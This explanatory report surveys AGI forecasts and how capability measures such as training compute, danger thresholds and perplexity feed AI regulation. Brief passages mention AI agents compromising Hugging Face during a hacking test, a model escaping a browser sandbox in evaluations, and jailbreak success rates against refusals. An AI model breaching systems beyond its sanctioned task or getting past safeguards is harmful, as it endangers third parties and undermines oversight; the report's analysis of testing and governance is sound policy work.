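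In the April and May survey, the median estimate of the chance of AGI arriving before 2100 was 80%. Assuming it does, the median arrival year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Without that assumption, the dates would be later because they would include the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions about AGI. The question on "weakly general AI" requires one system to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game, among other things. The question on the "first general AI system" adds a longer Turing test and a robotics task, assembling a model car. In July 2026 the forecasts were August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the stronger one.

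Roughly 1,800 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other, so the four-year gap probably comes mostly from the different targets rather than from who answered. The gap was far larger in a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, where the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Full automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, which explains some of the 69 years, but the wording of the question probably matters too.

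Different definitions can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. The project's milestone, TED-AI, has to outperform top experts, which is at least as hard as the panel's milestone of outperforming a 90th-percentile professional. Yet the project gives TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, more than 20 years before the panel's median date. The project assumes no deliberate slowdown, and its forecasters had seen METR's findings, which the panel hadn't. But Kokotajlo's forecasts were decades earlier than the panel's even before METR published those findings, so most of the disagreement must be about the speed of progress.

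Sarma and colleagues attribute such disagreements largely to differing views on whether existing methods are sufficient for AGI. People who think more computing power and modest improvements will be enough tend to expect AGI by the early 2030s. Those who think it needs new ideas usually give dates from the mid-2030s to after 2050, depending on how radical they expect those ideas to be.

Some forecasts give a date without making the target clear. Inc. Russia reported in late November that Shane Legg had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%. If he was using the definition he helped popularize, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, his target is much easier to reach than TED-AI, and he could consistently give a far lower probability to AI that outperforms top experts by 2028.

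### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked 15 experts which questions the field should study first. The experts' priorities included how to check forecasts before their final date, how to make forecasts useful for decisions, and how good the measures of performance are. Checking forecasts early is still difficult. No AGI forecast has come true, so people have to judge forecasters by their predictions about smaller steps.

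The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario. In August it estimated that real progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

This average combines very different results. In an earlier grading, which put the pace at 65%, coding uplift was at 17% of the prediction and revenue was at 80%, according to Second Thoughts. Revenue later overtook the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario also had China consolidating its AI projects by mid-2026, which the project doesn't think has happened. Any single grade depends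 on which measures the project chose and how it weighted them.

Most other forecasters expected less progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares results with forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025. His own forecasts for the first two measures below were higher than most:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
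|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a value between the fast and slow trends. He also didn't fully appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can reflect about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

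The first reason probably applies to many forecasters, so their errors weren't independent. A panel that misjudges one change of pace will underestimate dozens of benchmarks at once, which is weaker evidence of poor judgement than dozens of separate mistakes would be. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The record is therefore good evidence that forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, but weaker evidence that forecasts of AGI are too late by a similar amount, especially when the definition of AGI covers every desk job.

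Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, though mathematicians may take several years to validate it.

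Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions, in which experts did no better than non-experts and tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they made the prediction. In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast dates later, and in 2026 he moved them earlier three times. He was right to respond to new evidence, but no plan should depend on the accuracy of a forecast that moves by a year or more within a few months.

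### Evidence that could settle the disagreements

Sarma and colleagues propose indicators for three disputes that separate forecasters:

| Dispute | What to track | What the results would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Can current methods reach AGI with more computing power? | performance on unfamiliar problems, especially after training runs that cost $10 billion or more | continued gains would favour current methods, and a plateau would favour the need for new ones |
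| How quickly will AI improve once it does AI research? | the share of that research AI automates, and its contribution to new ideas | a rapid rise would make a sudden acceleration more plausible |
| How quickly will AI change the economy? | adoption beyond pilot projects, and national productivity | visible gains would favour a fast transformation |

Some of these indicators have moved since the review was written in early 2026. The review described leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, which is now close to saturation. This only partly supports the people who think current methods are enough, because both sides expected benchmark scores to keep rising. They disagree about whether models can handle problems unlike those in their training, and a high score doesn't settle this because the leading models' 2026 training data isn't public.

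The review suggests that planners reconsider slow scenarios if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Whether Anthropic has passed that point depends on what counts as "substantially". According to the company's index, in August Claude led 26% of its research and development, and either led or collaborated on more than 90%. Sarma and colleagues also warn that a laboratory may need more automation just to keep progress at its current rate. It is better to measure both the share of work that AI performs and, as METR tried to do, the pace of progress itself.

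The dispute over AI's effect on the economy may last longest. Sarma and colleagues point out that weak productivity statistics are consistent both with a technology that changes little and with one whose benefits take years to appear. Even a system much better than today's might not change the statistics at first.

P-Zero Research is testing research taste as a new indicator of AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers in preliminary results. Such tests could help show whether AI is getting better at choosing experiments or only at running them, though the most valuable research choices often can't be checked quickly.

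Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in late November OpenAI published the record of its models' *perplexity* in pretraining, the main stage of training on text, and suggested that other companies do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity changes smoothly and needs no exam questions, so it avoids some of the problems of benchmarks. But companies could compare their figures only if they tested on the same text and divided it into pieces in the same way. Forecasters would also have to work out how a given fall in perplexity affects a model's abilities, a relationship that Sarma and colleagues consider unclear.

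## Using capability measures in governance

Governments can tie rules to measurements of existing AI systems rather than to forecast dates, which could make a rule start far too early or too late. Officials use these measurements to describe a system before deciding how to treat it, to set the point at which a duty begins, and to notice when existing rules no longer fit the technology.

### Describing a system where people use it

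The *OECD Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, which the OECD (2022) designed for policymakers, describes a system along five dimensions:

- **People & Planet:** who uses the system, whom it affects, whether they can opt out, and what it could do to rights, well-being, the environment and jobs
- **Economic Context:** the sector and business function, how widely an organization uses the system, and whether an essential service depends on it
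- **Data & Input:** where the data come from, who or what collected them, and whether they identify anyone
- **AI Model:** whether the model works from rules that people wrote, from data or from both, and how its developers built it
- **Task & Output:** what the system does, such as recognizing or forecasting, and how far it acts on its own results

A checklist from the OECD (2022) turns these into questions. One of the OECD's own examples is a system that scores loan applicants. The first two rows below are its answers, and the other three apply the checklist to a bank where an employee makes the final decision:

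| Dimension | Credit-scoring system |
|---|---|
| People & Planet | bank employees with little AI expertise use it; it affects consumers and the bank; consumers can't opt out; it could affect equality, property, and economic and social rights |
| Economic Context | finance and insurance; for profit; a disruption would affect essential services |
| Data & Input | personal profiles and repayment records, plus rules that people wrote |
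| AI Model | statistical, built from past loans |
| Task & Output | forecasts repayment and recommends a decision, which a person can ignore |

When a bank uses AI to score applicants, most of the risk comes from what the bank does with the score. A furniture shop could use a similar model to predict which customers will buy a second sofa, and a bad prediction would cost it a few dollars. The OECD's capability scales can't distinguish between these uses because they rate what AI can do, regardless of where people use it. The classification of the bank's system also changes if the bank lets it reject applicants without human review, even though its capabilities stay the same.

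The OECD tested the framework in a survey that asked 151 people to each classify one of seven systems. They agreed more about specific applications than about general ones such as voice assistants. On average, only 56% of answers about a system's level of autonomy matched. This disagreement is a serious weakness for regulating language models, which are among the most general kinds of software. The OECD's experts classified GPT-3 but noted that most of its functions would depend on the final application.

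Some harms also happen before an AI system has any application. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, when they had no customer or business sector. A rule meant to prevent such harms has to depend on something known during development.

### Counting the operations used in training

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Developers have to plan for it, so they know roughly what it will be before they start. For a standard language model, a common approximation is

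$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

That would put it just above the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore *systemic risk*, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

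A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can rebut the presumption by arguing that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on evidence such as benchmark results, the kinds of input the model handles and how many businesses use it.

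The main state laws in the United States set a higher threshold and add a test of company size:

| Law | Training compute | Heaviest duties fall on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | more than $10^{25}$ operations | any developer of such a model | in force for these models since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | more than $10^{26}$, including later fine-tuning | developers with annual revenue above $500 million | in force since January 2026 |
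| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | more than $10^{26}$ | developers with annual revenue above $500 million | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The tenfold difference between the European and American compute thresholds amounts to only 15 to 20 months of growth if the compute used to train leading models keeps growing four- to sixfold a year, as it has since 2010.

Compute is still only a proxy for what a model can do. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a developer could match the model above a year later with $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations, well under the European threshold. A count of operations misses such gains in efficiency. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment from someone at METR that efficiency gains seem to be a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

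*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to argue that rules tied only to the scale of training will be incomplete. Much recent progress came from further training after the main run and from giving models more computing power while they answer. For example, GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 varied widely with its reasoning effort, although its training compute did not change. Outsiders would also struggle to enforce a rule based on training compute, because developers have stopped publishing that figure for many closed models.

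These are good reasons not to base burdensome restrictions on compute alone, but they are weaker objections to using compute to decide which models to test. If a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP wrongly flags a model, its developer loses some time on evaluations. The threshold can also apply before the model is finished.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

A *capability threshold* targets the risk more directly. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, High is one of two levels for cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026.

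A model is rated Critical if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

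Anthropic defines its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons by whom a model could help and what it could help them do. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers help to more capable groups, such as a moderately funded team with expert support, with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

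Evidence is much easier to get for the cyber thresholds than for the biological ones. Testers can let a model attack a copy of a real browser and see whether the attack works. Nobody can responsibly test whether a novice with a chatbot can make a biological weapon, so evaluators use substitutes such as written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. They also need a comparison group. If 40% of novices complete a laboratory task with the model and 35% complete it with a search engine, the model's contribution is only 5 percentage points. Even a large difference might not carry over to the dangerous version of the task.

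### How Astra became "Critical"

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then unreleased. It based this conclusion on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on expert assessments. Before it knew whether Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security controls, restricted network access and tools, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions.

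OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) answered this 25 days later. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

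OpenAI used the same wording for the threshold in August and September, so Astra's status changed because of new evidence, not a change in the threshold. It is less clear how well the evidence fits that wording. The first condition requires attacks on "many" critical systems, while the company described results for one browser engine, a browser and an operating system. The condition also rules out human intervention, but OpenAI claims in its summary only that Astra can work without a person guiding each step. OpenAI didn't say which of the two conditions Astra met.

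The designation still deserves more trust than "not Critical" would, since failed attacks might only mean that the testers used poor prompts or tools. The label also caused delays and extra work for OpenAI, although it may have been good advertising to security customers.

A Critical rating doesn't prohibit release. OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk, and began releasing Astra two days later with limits on advanced cyber work. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made five would still get past Astra's refusals at least once about 36% of the time ($1 - 0.915^5$). OpenAI has other layers of protection, including classifiers and account monitoring, so 36% isn't the chance of a successful attack.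 But a threshold policy still needs good tests of safeguards as well as of capabilities.

### Acting when the tests are inconclusive

OpenAI had an answer within a month, but some tests may stay inconclusive for much longer. A model that succeeds on 12 of 20 tasks has an observed success rate of 60%, with a 95% interval from about 39% to 78%. If a policy sets the threshold at 70%, this result can't show whether the model is above or below it. More tasks would narrow the interval, but an expert may need weeks to build each good one.

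The case for precaution is that waiting can cost much more than acting. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, $L$ the expected harm if a model over the threshold goes out without safeguards, $r$ the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and $C$ their cost. The safeguards are worth having if

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

If safeguards cost $500 million and would prevent half of a $20 billion loss, they are worth the money whenever the probability of that loss is above 5%. A developer can therefore justify them without believing that its model is probably dangerous.

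The weakness of this argument is that $L$ is mostly guesswork, and a large enough guess justifies almost any restriction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the general problem the *evidence dilemma*. As Xavier explains, governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof.

False alarms can also outnumber real ones when few models are dangerous. Suppose 10 of 100 models are over a danger threshold, and a cautious test flags 90% of those and 20% of the rest. It flags 9 dangerous models and 18 safe ones, so two thirds of its alarms are false, and it still misses one dangerous model.

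Each false alarm creates problems for users as well as for the developer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could block legitimate tasks, including ones unrelated to security.

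Restrictions can also make people less safe by keeping a tool from defenders. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. If defenders had waited another year for that model, attackers might have found some of the flaws first. The cost $C$ should include this loss of safety.

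A sensible policy would match the response to the strength of the evidence. When tests "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, a developer can isolate the model, limit access and pause the riskiest work, and can reverse all of these steps in a day. A ban on release is more burdensome, so it should require more evidence or a much larger possible harm. The policy should also set a deadline for more testing and name who decides if the results are still unclear. Otherwise, nobody may have a reason to resolve the question, and "cannot rule out" could become a permanent label.

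### Companies that grade themselves

OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, chose most of the tests, judged the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough. In August, Constantin reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. A company may have good reasons to rewrite its framework after an incident, but if it can change its own threshold, it can also relax it when a competitor gets ahead. Anthropic likewise defines and assesses CB-1 and CB-2 itself.

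Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November that the law take over part of this job. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes five rules:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training and using a model internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests.
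3. Evaluators would work inside companies with access like that of employees.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models.
5. Authorities could block training or use if capabilities passed set limits without matching progress on safeguards.

Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants required by law. The difference illustrates why voluntary limits are weak, since a company that waits three months on its own may fall behind competitors that don't wait.

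Some people think the proposal doesn't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. A ban would remove the developer's discretion over safeguards, but someone would still have to measure AI systems to decide which are too powerful, preferably before they are finished.

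Outside testing would reduce the conflict of interest, but testers who depend on a company for access and payment may hesitate to fail its models. They would also have to interpret any vague wording, and two honest laboratories could examine Astra's results and disagree about whether a few systems count as "many". Lawmakers would need to specify the tests, or the procedure for choosing them, as well as who runs them.

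### A common number for every developer

Each company now has its own thresholds, so "Critical" at OpenAI has no exact equivalent at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for a shared measure, with limits based partly on a model's perplexity in predicting text. Eight days later, OpenAI took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future* as a starting point for shared standards, under which developers would demonstrate safeguards before passing each limit.

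Perplexity has one advantage over compute: it falls when training becomes more efficient, even if the number of operations stays the same. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, while skills in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the models' uncertainty about the next token fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely options to fewer than 2.3.

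Those numbers also show how hard it would be to choose a limit, since nobody could have predicted which skills would appear at 0.9 or at 0.8. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists problems that Pachocki himself raised. Training a model to reason at length makes it drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a developer could stay under the limit while its model became much more dangerous. The lowest possible perplexity is also unknown, and small improvements near it could bring large gains in ability.

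PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also objects that laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable, which regulators could partly address by testing every model on the same private text. A more basic problem is that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning. Like compute, perplexity could be a useful early trigger for further tests, but it would be a poor substitute for testing whether a model can break into a bank's systems. Pachocki did not specify a first limit or a date.

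### Noticing that a rule is out of date

Officials can also use measurements to spot problems with their own rules. Xavier's April 2026 framework for public institutions begins with a team that monitors AI capabilities, including how long systems can work autonomously, which tools they can use, and how reliable they are in particular fields. The team looks for new abilities that make new kinds of harm or delegation plausible.

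For example, a benefits office might allow an AI assistant to draft letters but not to open claimants' files, and its rules might require only that a clerk read every letter. If monitoring then shows that similar assistants can complete whole claims on their own, managers will probably want to give them that job. The rule about letters would still work, but it would no longer cover the main risk, so the office needs to know what the new system can do before buying it.

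Xavier recommends that institutions agree in advance on "if-then" responses: if a certain ability or pattern of incidents appears, the institution tightens access, orders an independent review or suspends the system. He also wants a full review every three or six months, and plans that still work if progress slows, continues or speeds up. This approach is a better basis for policy than a forecast date because the institution doesn't have to decide which forecaster is right. However, Xavier built the framework from existing reports and studies and hasn't tested it. A small agency is also unlikely to have the staff for the monitoring, so it would make sense for one national body to do it and share the results.

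The faster a measured ability grows, the more often rules based on it need review. If time horizons double every four months, they grow about 2.8-fold in six months and 512-fold in three years. At the slower rate of 196 days per doubling, they grow about 48-fold in three years. These figures are not predictions, but at either rate, a three-year-old assumption about what AI can do is likely to be wrong.

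This matters to the debate over state AI rules in the United States, which still has no comprehensive federal AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the proposed Frontier AI Act would override state rules for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected that "Three years is a lifetime in AI". A technology industry representative replied that companies need consistent national rules, and that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026) also calls a patchwork of state rules costly and confusing. They have a point, but Congress could set one national standard and still require somebody to review it every year.

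Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national standards for audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the shape of any AI legislation is unclear and that states may move faster.

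### Adjustable thresholds and predictable law

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, would build constant revision into the rules themselves. They argue that fixed categories such as "high-risk" go out of date because developers update systems and people come to use them differently. Under their proposal, *dimensional governance*, regulators would keep measuring a system on three dimensions and adjust the thresholds as evidence accumulates:

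- **Decision authority:** who really makes the decision, a person, the system or both
- **Process autonomy:** how far the system operates without human supervision
- **Accountability configuration:** who answers for the result, and how someone harmed by it can challenge it

Engin and Hand compare their approach to body mass index, where doctors measure weight against height on a continuous scale and set adjustable thresholds at 25 and 30 for "overweight" and "obese". Engin and Hand want to keep legal categories too. For example, the risk tiers of the EU's AI Act could set minimum requirements, while measurements determined how much oversight a system needed within its tier.

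They suggest watching for four changes:

| Threshold | What changes |
|---|---|
| Verification to delegation | people can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples |
| Process to outcome | understanding how the system works is no longer enough, so overseers have to check its results |
| Information to authority | the system stops just recommending and starts deciding |
| Individual to collective | several systems interact, so overseers have to watch the whole network |

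The bank's credit-scoring system could cross the third threshold without any change to its software. Engin and Hand cite research in which people reviewing credit decisions increasingly deferred to the algorithm. If employees overrule 20% of recommendations in the first year and 1% in the third, the system may be making the decisions in practice, although the OECD framework would still classify it as a system employees can ignore.

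An override rate of 1% may mean that the bank's employees have stopped checking the recommendations, or that the recommendations have improved. The bank could find out which by inserting some applications with known errors and counting how many its employees catch. If they catch 18 of 20, the low rate probably reflects good recommendations, but if they catch only 3, they have stopped checking. Few organizations run tests like this, and Engin and Hand acknowledge that their dimensions still lack validated measures.

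The main legal objection to adjustable rules is that companies and citizens need to know in advance what the law requires. A bank that spends two years building a compliant system could reasonably complain if the threshold moves a month before launch. Engin and Hand reply that adjustable rules can offer a different kind of certainty. A company couldn't be sure its system would stay low-risk, but it would know the dimensions, the current thresholds and the process for changing them. They also warn against thresholds that react to every small fluctuation.

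Adjustable thresholds can work if the law limits how they change. Many countries adjust tax brackets for inflation every year, and taxpayers cope because the formula is public and the new figures don't apply to past income. AI thresholds could likewise change on a fixed date each year, after six months' notice, with an emergency procedure for sudden dangers. Without such limits, a regulator could change the thresholds at will, and a court would have trouble upholding a fine.

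Existing laws already allow modest adjustments. The European Commission can amend the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model, and the legislature then decides. Both laws start from a count of operations, which an auditor can check against a developer's records. Decision authority has no comparable unit yet, so for now regulators can better use it to choose what to investigate than to decide whom to fine.
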